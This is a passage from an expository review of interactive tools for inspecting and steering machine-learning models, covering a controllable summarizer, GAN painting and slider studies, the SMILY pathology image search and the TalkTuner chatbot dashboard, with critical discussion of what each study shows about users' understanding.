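Next Anna types "the water is...", and the model completes the sentence to say that "the water is very likely wet for a longer period of time" than scientists had thought. In the researchers' account, she objects only to the tense and changes "is" to "was". When she leaves the editing mode, the system runs backward inference again and updates the underlines. But the corrected sentence still makes no sense, since presumably Mars was wet, not the water. The display showed a plausible source for the words but no sign that the model had combined them wrongly. Gehrmann and colleagues don't remark on this, although it is a good example of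 a content hook's limits, since the hook controls which material the model may copy but not whether the result is true.

For the last sentence, Anna looks for a box without a red border, which means the summary hasn't used that sentence yet. She picks one about the depth of the ancient ocean. The model repeats it almost word for word, but attributes it to "nasa scientists" where the article names a researcher. She removes a repeated "nasa scientists say", checks how many boxes now have red borders, and is satisfied with her six sentences.

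The tool runs backward inference automatically after every edit because it changes only the highlights. Forward inference can overwrite the summary, so it runs only when the user asks for it. Gehrmann and colleagues took this approach from earlier work on writing assistants, which found that waiting for a request was the least intrusive option.

### Did anyone test what users understood?

The paper's main evidence is an imagined session by an invented user, Anna. Gehrmann and colleagues write that her interactions help her form a mental picture of the model's behavior, but they ran no controlled study of whether real users form one or whether it is accurate. They also don't compare the tool with an ordinary summarizer on speed or summary quality.

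They did test versions of the interface on people while designing it. An early version showed the user's selection, the model's selection and the backward result in separate views, but in internal tests only a combined view was useful, because people otherwise had to keep switching. People also had more control over the content when they built up a summary from a short first suggestion than when they corrected a long one. This was partly because the model's training data had included few summaries of more than three sentences, and it wrote badly when the tool forced it to produce longer ones. In his dissertation, Gehrmann calls the tests of the combined view pilot studies, but he reports no user study of the finished tool there either.

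A user study of the summarizer would have been feasible. In the same dissertation, Gehrmann describes a controlled study of another interface, which helps people judge whether a computer wrote a text. That interface raised their success rate from 54 percent, barely better than guessing, to over 72 percent. For the summarizer, researchers could ask people to predict whether the model can still mention a fact after they deselect the sentence containing it, and compare people who saw the red underlines with people who didn't.

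Such a study would also have to check whether the model influences the user. Gehrmann worries that a first draft with a more negative tone than Anna intended might affect her own view of the article, and he cites research showing that predictive keyboards affect the sentiment and length of what people write. Gehrmann and colleagues raise a similar concern that CSI could guide users toward what the model has learned. A user's selections might then agree with the model's more and more over a session, which could look like growing understanding when she had only stopped disagreeing.

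### The cost of building the model around the user

Unlike steering, CSI requires somebody to build the hook into the model, which is its main drawback. This was easier with the summarizer because its copying mechanism already offered a natural place to intervene. The content selector also needed little training data. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush took a summarizer trained on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, applied it to the *New York Times*, and improved its score by over 5 points with a selector trained on only 1,000 sentences from the new source. They also tried three ways of building the selection into the summarizer's own training, and all three did worse than adding it afterward.

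More hooks would give users more control, but they make a model harder to train, can make its output worse, and may overwhelm users. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore used only one kind of hook and left open how many would be useful. A hook can also impose a constraint that the model can't meet well. They give the example of a poetry tool whose suggestions might be ruined if it had to find a rhyme for any line a person writes. Each CSI system suits one task, so a team can reuse its techniques on the next project but not the whole system. Gehrmann and colleagues think building one can still be worthwhile, since companies often use a program for many years. They rule out CSI for large amounts of data because a person has to oversee each result.

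This effort is wasted if the hook doesn't match how users think about the task. Any writer already asks "Which parts of this article matter?", so Anna needs no knowledge of neural networks to answer it. A hook for some other internal variable could be just as easy to set but mean nothing to her. Gehrmann and colleagues expect a CSI interface to immediately expose a hook that works too badly to support the user's mental model. That seems plausible for a hook that visibly fails, but less so for one that nearly always does what the user expects. For example, when a user deselects a sentence, the model can no longer copy it but can still paraphrase it.

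### What became of the approach

Two years later, some of the same researchers extended the idea of hooks. *GenNI* (Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for programs that turn tables of data into sentences, such as descriptions of restaurants. Before writing each word, the model chooses a control state, written as a letter and shown as a color. The model learned to use the letters for groups of similar words, rather than being given their meanings in advance, though its training encouraged it somewhat to match them to the table's columns.

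In their example, a chatbot designer named Alice wants descriptions that mention only the type of restaurant and its cuisine. She types a sample sentence, "the phoenix is a french pub", and backward inference returns the states FFJKECT, one letter for each word and one for the period. She makes this sequence a rule and checks what the model writes under it for other restaurants, which Strobelt and colleagues call forecasting. The table gives no cuisine for a pub called Strada, but the rule requires two words for the name and one for the cuisine, so the model repeats the name and invents a cuisine. Alice makes those words optional, and the model writes "strada is a pub".

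Anna's selection affected one summary, whereas Alice's rule will apply to every description the chatbot produces. Forecasting therefore gives Alice a quick way, which Anna lacked, to check whether her idea of what a hook does holds for cases she hasn't seen. The backward step also has a closer connection to the model, because Strobelt and colleagues trained it together with the network that writes the text, but it is still an approximation. Alice has to work harder than Anna to understand the hook, though, because she can't interpret a color until she has seen which words it goes with. Strobelt and colleagues designed the tool for model architects and for what they call technical editors, who know the task but not the model. In the two use cases they report, an architect used the tool and, in doing so, found a mistake in the model's code. They report no study with editors.

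A later paper, *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), criticizes CoAuthor, a tool for writing with a language model, because users can ask for suggestions but can't say what kind they want. Its proposed extension lets them require certain phrases or set a length. These constraints apply to the text itself, so a writer can check them by reading the suggestion and counting its words. She doesn't need to understand what happens inside the model to use them, and using them won't teach her. Crowd workers rated the quality of the resulting text, so the evaluation provides no evidence about users' understanding.

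GenNI kept the hook and the backward step, while the CoAuthor extension gave writers control without requiring them to think about an internal choice. Two research systems are too few to show which route writing tools have generally taken since. The CoAuthor extension's approach has a practical advantage, because a writer who wants a shorter paragraph can ask for one without first learning what the model's variables mean.

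## Painting and sliders for image generators

Gehrmann and colleagues had to build the hook into their summarization model. Researchers who study image generators have been able to skip that step, because some of these models have learned internal variables that control recognizable things, such as trees and doors, without being designed to.

Much of this work concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks that train together. The generator turns a latent vector, which starts as a list of random numbers, into a picture. The discriminator receives a mix of these pictures and real photographs and classifies each one as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, so the generated pictures come to look more like the photographs. Training doesn't require labels for the objects in the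 photographs.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a generator of kitchen images whose latent vector has 512 numbers. The first layers work on a grid of 4 × 4 positions, and later layers use finer grids until the last one produces a picture of 256 × 256 pixels. Each unit has a separate activation at every position on its layer's grid. A unit in the fourth layer, where the grid is 8 × 8, has 64 activations, each tied to one part of the picture. Changing one of these activations mainly alters that part, which makes painting possible. A change to the latent vector can affect the whole picture, so a slider is a better control for it than a brush.

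### Which units draw the trees?

To find out what each unit does, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, first looked for units whose activity coincides with a type of object. They generated many pictures and ran a separate network that marks which pixels show a tree, a door and so on. For each unit, they enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the picture, kept the areas where the activation was above a threshold, and compared these with the marked objects:

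overlap score = area in both ÷ area in at least one

If a unit is active over 30 squares of a picture, trees cover 40, and 20 squares belong to both, the score is 20 ÷ (30 + 40 − 20) = 0.4. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34. The tables differed in color, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit wasn't tied to just one pattern of pixels. It was one of 31 units in its layer that matched tables or parts of tables.

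Many matches are much weaker than that. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching an object if their overlap score was above 0.05 and the unit agreed with the marked object on over 75 percent of pixels. They checked the labels against people's descriptions of 512 units in a generator of living rooms. For 201 of these units, at least half of the people chose the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of the 201 a confident label, and for 149 of those labels, most raters agreed. In one of the five failures, people had called a unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 pictures in which it was most active, but across 1,000 pictures it was active on ceilings more often. The pictures that activate a unit most can therefore mislead people about what it usually does.

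Overlap has the same weakness as a probe's reading, because a unit can be active where trees appear without helping to draw them. Bau and colleagues therefore switched sets of units off by forcing their activations to 0, and on by forcing them to a high value. They measured the effect as the object's average area with the units on minus its average area with them off. In a generator of churches, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the generator computes more of the scene than appears in the picture, although later layers might also have filled the gaps from the surroundings.

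Almost half of the tree pixels survived, so other units must also contribute to trees. Similarly, the activity of a "window" unit in the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive. A label such as "tree unit" is accurate if a user takes it to mean that the unit helps to draw trees, but not if she takes it to mean that the unit draws all of them.

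Looking at units can nevertheless lead to correct predictions. In about ten minutes, Bau and colleagues picked out 20 units that were active on visible glitches, and then switched them off. People judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original in 72.4 percent of comparisons, against 49.9 percent when the researchers switched off 20 random units. This confirmed what the researchers had inferred from inspecting the model, but they were specialists who knew what a unit was and how to check.

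### Painting with units

GANPaint lets users apply the same interventions with a brush. The user picks a concept, such as a tree, a door or a dome, and draws or erases it. At every position under the brush, the program sets the 20 units for that concept to a high value to draw it, or to 0 to erase it. The later layers then compute the pixels, so the user doesn't choose the object's exact shape or color. When Bau and colleagues painted a dome over a church's steeple, the generator replaced the steeple and blended the dome into the building. GANPaint is a collaborative interface because it gives the user this control over internal values.

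The first version only worked on pictures that the generator had made. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) extended it to people's own photographs, which required finding internal values that would reproduce each photograph. The generator could produce only a rough likeness, so an edit would also have changed parts of the picture that the user hadn't touched. The method solves this by making a copy of the generator for each photograph. It keeps the copy's early layers, which determine what objects are present and where, and adjusts the later layers until everything outside the brush strokes matches the original. This takes up to 30 seconds, so the user sees a rougher preview while painting.

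Someone who edits a photograph this way is using a slightly altered model. Where a door can go should still depend mostly on the original generator, because the early layers are the same. The door's texture is weaker evidence about the original, since it partly comes from layers that the program has adjusted to fit one photograph. People in the researchers' perception studies preferred these edits to those of methods that paste in parts of other pictures, but that preference only concerns the quality of the pictures.

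### Doors that never appear

The brush strokes that have no effect may be the most instructive. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to the same high value at different positions in pictures of churches. This usually produced a door when the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and the door's size, angle, material and style suited the wall, but it produced nothing in the sky or on a tree.

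The door units therefore don't determine on their own whether a door appears. To find where the edit lost its effect, Bau and colleagues traced it through the later layers. It changed the last layers more when it was near a building than when it was near trees or sky. The later layers evidently combine the door units with information about the surroundings, but the researchers left open how those layers suppress the door.

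A person who tries to paint a door in the sky and finds that no door appears could correctly conclude that this generator places doors according to context. She could also conclude that the brush is broken, that a programmer added a rule against doors there, or that the model understands what doors are for. One failed stroke doesn't rule out any of these explanations. If she tried the same brush on a nearby wall, she would at least see that it works, and if she read about the training, she would find out that the model learned from church photographs without being given any such rule.

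Erasing has limits too. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units per type of object removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs usually only shrank. Windows in bedrooms were about as hard to remove as the tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how optional each object is, since conference rooms nearly always have chairs and building codes require windows in bedrooms. But 20 units may also have been too few of the units that draw the object. The living room generator, for instance, had 65 sofa units in a single layer. A user who finds an object hard to erase can't tell whether it is essential to how the model generates the scene or just spread over many units.

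The papers on GAN Dissection and GANPaint focus on the models and the pictures, so they don't show what non-specialists would conclude from a few minutes of painting. The evidence on sliders is better.

### Sliders without names

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) studied how 138 people used sliders to control StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces. Each slider moved the face's latent vector along one direction, as the formality slider did for text. The researchers used the top directions from a principal component analysis of the model's latent vectors, rather than choosing directions for named attributes such as age or hair, so a slider might control something easy to describe or a mixture of things.

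Participants used sliders to change a random face until it matched a target face. All sliders started at 0, and the program created the target by applying random slider settings to the same starting face. With one slider and a target setting of −2.2, for example, moving the slider to −2.2 would give a perfect match. The two faces appeared side by side. Participants had no time limit and decided for themselves when they had succeeded or wanted to skip the task.

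Each person did the task with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, once with plain sliders and once with "filmstrips". A filmstrip slider has five small faces along its length, which show how the picture would look with the slider at each point. Designers call this feedforward, meaning information about an action's result before the user acts. All the sliders act on the same face, so moving one changes the previews on the rest. With ten sliders, the screen shows 50 small faces besides the two large ones.

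| Measure | With each added slider | With filmstrips instead of plain sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Slider movements | 19 percent more | Fewer, and slower growth |
| Switches from one slider to another | 27 percent more | Slower growth |
| Moves past the correct setting | More | Fewer, and slower growth |
| Time to finish | About 23 seconds longer | No significant difference |
| Likeness of the final face to the target | Lower | No significant difference |
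| Chance of success, as judged by the participant | Lower | No significant difference |
| Mental demand, effort and frustration | Higher | No significant difference |
| Ratings of how interpretable the sliders were | Lower | No significant difference |

The percentages in the middle column apply to plain sliders. Filmstrips helped most when there were many sliders. In Dang and colleagues' statistical model, each added slider raised the number of movements by only about 7 percent when filmstrips were shown (the coefficients were 0.18 for an added slider and −0.11 for its combination with filmstrips, and e^(0.18 − 0.11) = 1.07). In the raw averages, the number stopped rising after four sliders.

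Previews also changed how people worked. With plain sliders, participants usually started at the top and tried one slider after another. Their settings moved away from the target at first, apparently because they were finding out what each slider did. With filmstrips, this initial movement away from the target didn't occur, and people moved between sliders in a more varied order. They seem to have used the pictures to choose which slider to adjust next. But the time spent looking at the pictures and waiting 0.7 to 2.5 seconds for them to update may have canceled out any gain in speed. Still, among the 51 participants who commented on how easy the sliders were to interpret, 37 percent said they preferred filmstrips and 8 percent plain sliders.

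Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders in products for general users. That limit is probably sensible for unnamed directions, and the researchers expect clearer directions to be less taxing. The evidence is weaker because everyone did the tasks in order of increasing difficulty. The researchers point out that practice would have favored the tasks with many sliders, so the true burden of extra sliders might be even greater than measured. But tiredness in a session of about 45 minutes would have had the opposite effect.

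### Matching a face without understanding the sliders

Most participants reported completing most of the tasks, even though they found the sliders harder to interpret when there were more of them. Dang and colleagues conclude that previews help people predict which slider to move and how, but not necessarily understand what it controls. They call what people gained "interaction knowledge", knowing how to use a system without necessarily being able to explain it. Of the 78 people who answered a question about improvements, 35 percent wanted labels on the sliders.

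That conclusion relies on ratings and comments. Participants did not have to describe what a slider did or predict its effect on a new face, so the study provides good evidence of how they behaved and how confident they felt, but only indirect evidence of how much they understood.

The task can't fill this gap, because a person can solve it without learning anything about the sliders. She can move the first slider until the face on screen looks as much like the target as possible, do the same with each of the others, and repeat until nothing improves. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the task in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, acknowledged this possibility but expected people to be faster and more reliable when they understood what the controls meant. Their screen also showed the remaining distance to the target. According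 to Dang and colleagues, some users relied on that number alone and ignored what the sliders meant, so GANSlider left it out.

Ross and colleagues wanted to compare models, not the people using them. On artificial datasets, they tested models built to have meaningful controls, such as an object's size or position, against models whose controls mixed these properties together. Performance on the task distinguished the two kinds much more reliably than a quiz in which people guessed the value of one hidden control. Average performance can therefore be a useful measure of how interpretable a model is, even though one person's success doesn't show that she understood it. To test her understanding, researchers could remove the previews after some practice, show her a new face and ask which slider would make it smile.

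### When one slider changes several things

Part of the difficulty is that the direction a slider follows to add glasses to a face may also make the person look older or change their gender. Researchers call this entanglement. In *GANravel*, Evirgen and Chen (2023) also use the term for directions that only work on some pictures, such as one that can't put glasses on young people. They trace entanglement to the way someone found the direction and to biases in the model.

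GANravel lets users build a direction from examples and then remove its unwanted effects. To make a glasses slider, the user picks a few faces with glasses and, optionally, some without. The program takes the difference between the two groups' averages, as the Embedding Projector does for a custom axis. If the user picks only faces with glasses, the program compares their average with that of 10,000 random faces. The user then tries the direction on several test faces and looks for unwanted changes.

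Her first remedy is to change the weights of the examples. Imagine that two numbers describe each face, one for glasses and one for age, and that the average random face is at (0, 0). The user has picked three older people with glasses, each at (1, 1), and one younger person with glasses at (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0.5), so the direction adds age along with glasses. If she raises the younger person's weight from 1 to 3, the average becomes

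(3 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1)) ÷ 6 = (1, 0)

and the direction no longer affects age. The real vectors have one number for each of the generator's many units, and none of them is labeled "age". The user has to judge by eye whether the test faces are still getting older.

Weights work less well for local changes, such as a mouth that closes when the glasses appear. To fix these, the user paints over part of a test face and chooses whether to preserve or discard changes there. GANravel measures how much each unit's activity overlaps with the painted area, much as GAN Dissection does with marked objects. It then strengthens or weakens the direction's effect on the units that overlap most.

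Evirgen and Chen tested the tool in two studies with 16 people each. In the first, participants built directions for glasses, smiling and age, and for lipstick, larger eyes and curlier hair. Some built the second set first. The researchers used a program that detects 40 facial attributes to compare the glasses, smiling and age directions with those from four other methods. GANravel's directions produced the intended change about as often as the others. On average, they removed 3.4 percent of the 40 attributes and introduced 4.6 percent, or fewer than two attributes in each case. InterFaceGAN, the next best method, removed 6.3 percent and introduced 8.8 percent.

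The comparison was somewhat uneven, because participants spent nearly nine minutes on each direction and revised it as they went, while three of the other methods supplied theirs automatically. Comparing each participant's first and last versions of a direction is more informative. The share of attributes lost fell by about 5 to 8 percentage points between them, but the rate of intended changes didn't rise significantly. The first version of the slider usually added the glasses already, and participants' revisions went into removing the side effects.

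In the second study, participants made dog memes. Directions made with GANravel preserved the dog's breed better than those made with GANzilla, an earlier tool for finding directions, with similarity scores of 0.91 and 0.45. When participants used GANravel to clean their GANzilla directions, the score rose to 0.90.

### Did users learn how the directions work?

Some participants evidently built accurate intuitions. In the first study, their initial directions were 41 percent cleaner after they had completed three tasks, and they had started to spend more time choosing examples. One participant, who found few men with curly hair, chose mostly women for both groups so that gender would cancel out. Predicting and preventing this side effect is good evidence of understanding, but mainly of how averaging examples produces a direction, which the tool lets people observe directly. Another participant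 knew exactly what the weights did but wasn't sure how the masks worked.

Some participants may also have misunderstood why a direction failed on some of the test faces. Several blamed a limitation of the model or thought a better result wasn't possible, but another found that the lipstick direction started to work on more faces as they cleaned it. The first group may have been right about their own directions, but anyone who wrongly blames the model will stop before finding out. None of the 32 participants had used a GAN-based application, but all had at least five years of programming experience, so people without a technical background might find it harder to tell whether the model is limited or the direction needs more cleaning.

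What counts as a side effect also depends on the user. When participants were asked for a direction that makes faces older, some aimed for wrinkles and others for white hair. A slider that adds both is entangled for a user who only wants wrinkles, but it may suit one who wants a convincing old man.

Cleaning up a slider can hide a bias in the model. If the model associates glasses with age, an entangled slider changes both and makes that bias visible. The cleaned slider gives better control, but someone who sees only that version could conclude that the model treats glasses and age as unrelated.

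### From GANs to diffusion models

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues cite work that used dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to suppress and edit concepts in these models. As in GAN Dissection, researchers look for an internal variable associated with a concept and then change it, but here the variable is a feature extracted by a second network instead of one of the generator's own units.

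Other parts have not carried over as well. Huang and colleagues write that diffusion models have no real counterpart to a circuit, the small part of a language model that carries out a particular behavior. That may make it harder to explain why an edit fails, already an open question for the doors in the sky. Interfaces for the public also seem to be lagging. The only image generators among Huang and colleagues' eleven examples are the GANs behind GAN Dissection and GANPaint.

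Dang and colleagues expected extra sliders and previews to have similar effects in other models that produce pictures. Filmstrips would take more computation in a diffusion model, however. StyleGAN2 makes a picture in one pass through its network, and updating the previews still took up to 2.5 seconds on a server with several graphics processors. A diffusion model typically runs its network once for every step, so 50 previews could require hundreds of runs. One of the designs that Dang and colleagues proposed for future studies would show only the two ends of each slider, reducing the 50 previews to 20.

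## SMILY: pathologists refining an image search

Participants in the GANSlider study could compare the face on the screen with a target face. A pathologist searching for past cases that resemble a new patient's tissue has no such target, but her training lets her judge whether a result is relevant. She can therefore often tell when a search has gone wrong, even if she knows nothing about the neural network behind it.

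Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, studied pathologists assessing prostate cancer with SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), a search tool from Google. Pathologists assign the cancer a Gleason grade, which indicates its likely severity and helps determine the treatment. Different grades can look alike, so an unsure pathologist often searches textbooks or websites for similar images. With SMILY, she submits a picture of the tissue and gets back about 15 images at a time from past cases, with their diagnoses.

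A pathologist's idea of "similar" changes from case to case, and sometimes within a case. One pathologist who helped with the design might be interested in inflammation at one moment, then want the search to ignore it and consider everything around it.

### How the search measures similarity

The network turns each tissue image into an embedding of 128 numbers, and SMILY returns the stored images whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It measures these distances in all 128 dimensions, so it avoids the distortions caused by projecting embeddings into fewer dimensions.

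*Similar Image Search for Histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes how the network learned to produce embeddings. It received three pictures at a time, two from the same class and one from another, and training adjusted it to place the matching pair closer together. The training set contained about 500 million pictures of things like dogs, trees and manufactured objects, but none of tissue under a microscope, so the network never learned which resemblances matter for a diagnosis.

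The search was still useful. For prostate images, at least one of the first five results showed the same tissue feature as the query, such as a nerve or an artery, 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for an older image-matching method and 28.3 percent for random selection.

### Three ways to change the query

Refine-by-region lets the user crop the picture to the part that matters, such as one gland. The network computes an embedding for the crop. SMILY uses this embedding as the new query and searches only among stored crops of a similar size.

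With refine-by-example, the user picks search results that show what she is looking for, and SMILY uses the average of their embeddings as the new query. If she picks images with embeddings (3, 2) and (1, 4), the new query is (2, 3). Her own patient's image no longer affects the search. Cai and colleagues chose this design because pathologists found it easier to interpret results that stayed close to the chosen examples.

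Refine-by-concept gives her sliders with labels such as "Fused Glands". Moving one adds a multiple of that concept's direction to the query. Suppose the query is (1, 1), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the slider is at 0.5. The new query is

(1, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 1.4)

A stored image at (1, 0.8) was 0.2 from the old query and is 0.67 from the new one. Another at (1.4, 1.5) was 0.64 from the old query and is 0.14 from the new one, so it now ranks ahead of the first image in the results.

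The arithmetic is the same as for the formality slider, but here only the search uses the new vector, and no later network layers process it. Cropping is exploratory because it only varies the input. The other two tools change the representation that determines the results, so they are collaborative if "the model" means the whole search system. None of the three tools changes the neural network.

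To check that the tools worked, Cai and colleagues had pathologists rate on a seven-point scale how strongly a desired feature appeared in the results. The raters didn't know which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | New query | Rating before | Rating after | Cases with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By region | Embedding of the crop | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88 percent |
| By example | Average of the chosen results | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82 percent |
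| By concept | Original embedding plus a multiple of a direction | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99 percent |

The region test used 10 images, and the other two tests shared a separate set of 40. Refine-by-example sometimes backfired because the first results contained no good examples or because the chosen examples showed several features at once.

### How SMILY gets a direction for "fused glands"

The directions are concept activation vectors (CAVs), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced as a way to find human concepts in a network's activations. For SMILY, two pathologists marked which concepts each of 100 images showed. For each concept, a linear probe learned a boundary between the embeddings of images that showed it and those of a random selection that didn't. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the images with the concept.

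Vectors trained on only 20 labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees) to those trained on all the labels. Adding a new concept therefore takes few labels, but the comparison doesn't show that either vector matches what pathologists mean by the concept.

In a better test, another pathologist saw the images for each CAV without its name and correctly identified most of the concepts. For Fused Glands, the pathologist also named three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands biologically. Participants later found that the slider's maximum setting also brought up some benign stroma, a supporting tissue, because its small dots look like extremely fused glands. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes this kind of entanglement as a general property of CAVs, and adds that they can be inconsistent between layers and depend on where in the image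 a concept appears. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) examines another source of variation, the random choice of images without the concept.

Lowering a slider also surprised pathologists. Those who asked for fewer fused glands expected separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands at all. The slider was working correctly, since tissue without glands has no fused glands. Cai and colleagues responded by training new vectors with examples of the opposite concept as the negatives. This made the slider match what users expected, which is often better for a working tool, but users no longer had a reason to find out how the direction was defined.

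### What twelve pathologists reported

In the main study, 12 pathologists with 1 to 20 years of experience each assessed six prostate images. Cai and colleagues chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed. Each participant used SMILY for three images and a conventional interface for the other three, in random order. The conventional interface showed a grid of the most similar images with no way to refine the search. To avoid biasing the participants, the researchers called the interfaces "Version A" and "Version B".

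| Rating from 1 to 7 | SMILY | Conventional | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.034 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 | below 0.001 |
| Help with thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| Would continue using it | 5.6 | 2.7 | 0.001 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY to the conventional interface, 7 of them "totally", though their frustration didn't differ between the two. With the conventional interface, they paged through an average of 2.6 more screens of results after the first. With SMILY, they mostly stayed on the first screen and refined the search.

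Neither diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) nor confidence (p = 0.7) differed significantly between the interfaces. Cai and colleagues summarize this as an improvement "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", which is generous because each interface was used for only 36 diagnoses, and the study could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. They acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

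The higher trust is also hard to interpret. SMILY let users filter results by diagnosis and see a scatterplot of the results' distances from the query, so the trust ratings can't be credited to the three refinement tools alone. Cai and colleagues also cite work by Vaccaro and others on placebo settings, which change nothing but make people feel in control. The evidence that SMILY's tools did change the results comes from the blind ratings, not from the users' trust.

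### Were their theories about the search correct?

Pathologists formed theories about the search when its results surprised them. One guessed that it "must have been picking up on some of these single nuclei". Another blamed a large benign gland that took up a quarter of the picture, and a third suspected that the system was trying to imitate the human brain. Some used the refinement tools to test their theories, for example by cropping out a second gland and searching again.

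The pathologists also used the tools to work out whether a mistake was theirs or the search's. One participant kept getting images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, an abnormal growth of cells that can precede cancer, and began to doubt their own reading. The search might have found something they had missed, or matched on something irrelevant. Pathologists tried to settle such questions by removing whatever they thought was misleading the search, then running it again. Over time, some began to crop out misleading areas before searching.

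Cai and colleagues recorded these theories but didn't check whether they were true. They conclude that the tools gave users "some insight" by letting them test the algorithm. The observations are valuable because they show that experts will experiment with a model without being told to, but there are reasons to doubt that these experiments led them to the right answer.

Cropping out a gland also changes the size of the query, so SMILY searches a different set of stored crops. The results would probably change even if the gland had played no part in the original search. To rule this out, a pathologist could make a second crop of the same size that keeps the gland but leaves out something else. She would need to know that the query's size determines which crops SMILY searches to see why that comparison matters.

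Sliders are even easier to misread. If a pathologist suspects grade 4 and moves the Fused Glands slider up, the results will show more fused glands whatever her patient's tissue looks like. Since the extent of fusion helps distinguish grade 4 from grade 3, more of the results will probably carry a grade 4 diagnosis too, but that is little evidence about her patient's grade. One participant noticed the problem and wondered how much of the response came from "putting in my subjective interpretation". Others were reassured when repeated refinement brought up more and more images in the category they expected. Cai and colleagues name confirmation bias as a risk, though they saw no evidence that it had made decisions worse.

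Later experiments make that risk more plausible. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that pathologists' agreement with an AI system's advice depended on how close it was to their own first estimate, though this effect was weaker under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, correct or not. If so, they weren't telling the model's errors from their own. Those systems offered predictions rather than similar images, so the results may not carry over to SMILY.

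A direct test would use cases with an established diagnosis. In some, the search results would point to a feature the pathologist had overlooked, and in others they would match on an artifact. Researchers could ask participants which kind they were looking at, before and after refinement, and check their answers. The study already had some of the material for this, because it included images in which an irrelevant feature was larger than the relevant one.

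### Newer searches and what they measured

More recent studies have measured diagnoses more thoroughly than Cai and colleagues did. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) had 36 radiologists diagnose MRI scans of the eye socket, half of them with a similar-image search available. They could use websites and other references throughout. The radiologists were right in 73.6 percent of cases with the search and 63.2 percent without it (p = 0.049). But accuracy was lower with the search on 9 of the 48 cases, and on three of these it fell from two correct readers out of three to none.

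PathSearch, a search tool for whole microscope slides, produced larger gains in a smaller study. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, asked four pathologists to assess 50 slides, then assess them again a month later with the five most similar slides beside each one. Average accuracy rose from 51 to 81 percent for grading liver cancer and from 85 to 91 percent for detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Everyone had the search on the second reading, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the slides again. Every reader became more confident on both tasks, including one who got one more lymph node slide wrong than before. That one slide could be chance, but better average accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration.

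Both studies tested the value of seeing similar cases, not of refining the search. A doctor can benefit from a relevant past case without knowing why the system retrieved it.

Later work has continued to support refinement, increasingly through language. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) still recommends that pathologists select the region to search from, and leaves the effect on their performance to future work. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval*, combine an image and written text in one query and evaluate the method on a benchmark. Such queries could do a similar job to a concept slider without a separate CAV for each concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a language model to translate a written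 request into automatically labeled features, which are then used to search. This worked for anatomy and type of scan but not yet for demographic details, so a doctor who specified a patient's age might wrongly assume that the search had taken it into account.

Words can also mislead the search in ways an expert is well placed to notice. In an example from *ConMIL*, a language model described a type of breast cancer by how its individual cells look, and the system retrieved irrelevant patches of tissue. A pathologist reviewed the failures and rewrote the description to focus on how the tumor grows through the tissue.

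## TalkTuner: seeing and changing a chatbot's model of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chatbot dashboard built on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available language model tuned for conversation. Beside the chat, TalkTuner shows what the chatbot appears to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can judge what it shows because they know a lot about themselves, just as pathologists can judge SMILY's search results because they know what to look for in tissue. Users can also overrule any of the chatbot's inferences and ask for a new answer, which makes TalkTuner a collaborative interface.

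A chatbot's user model is the set of inferences it makes about the person it is talking to. These inferences can affect its answers even if the user has never mentioned the inferred attribute. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites evidence from Chen and colleagues that chatbots give longer and more detailed answers to users they take to be men than to those they take to be women. Users can't notice this difference if they see only the answers given to them.

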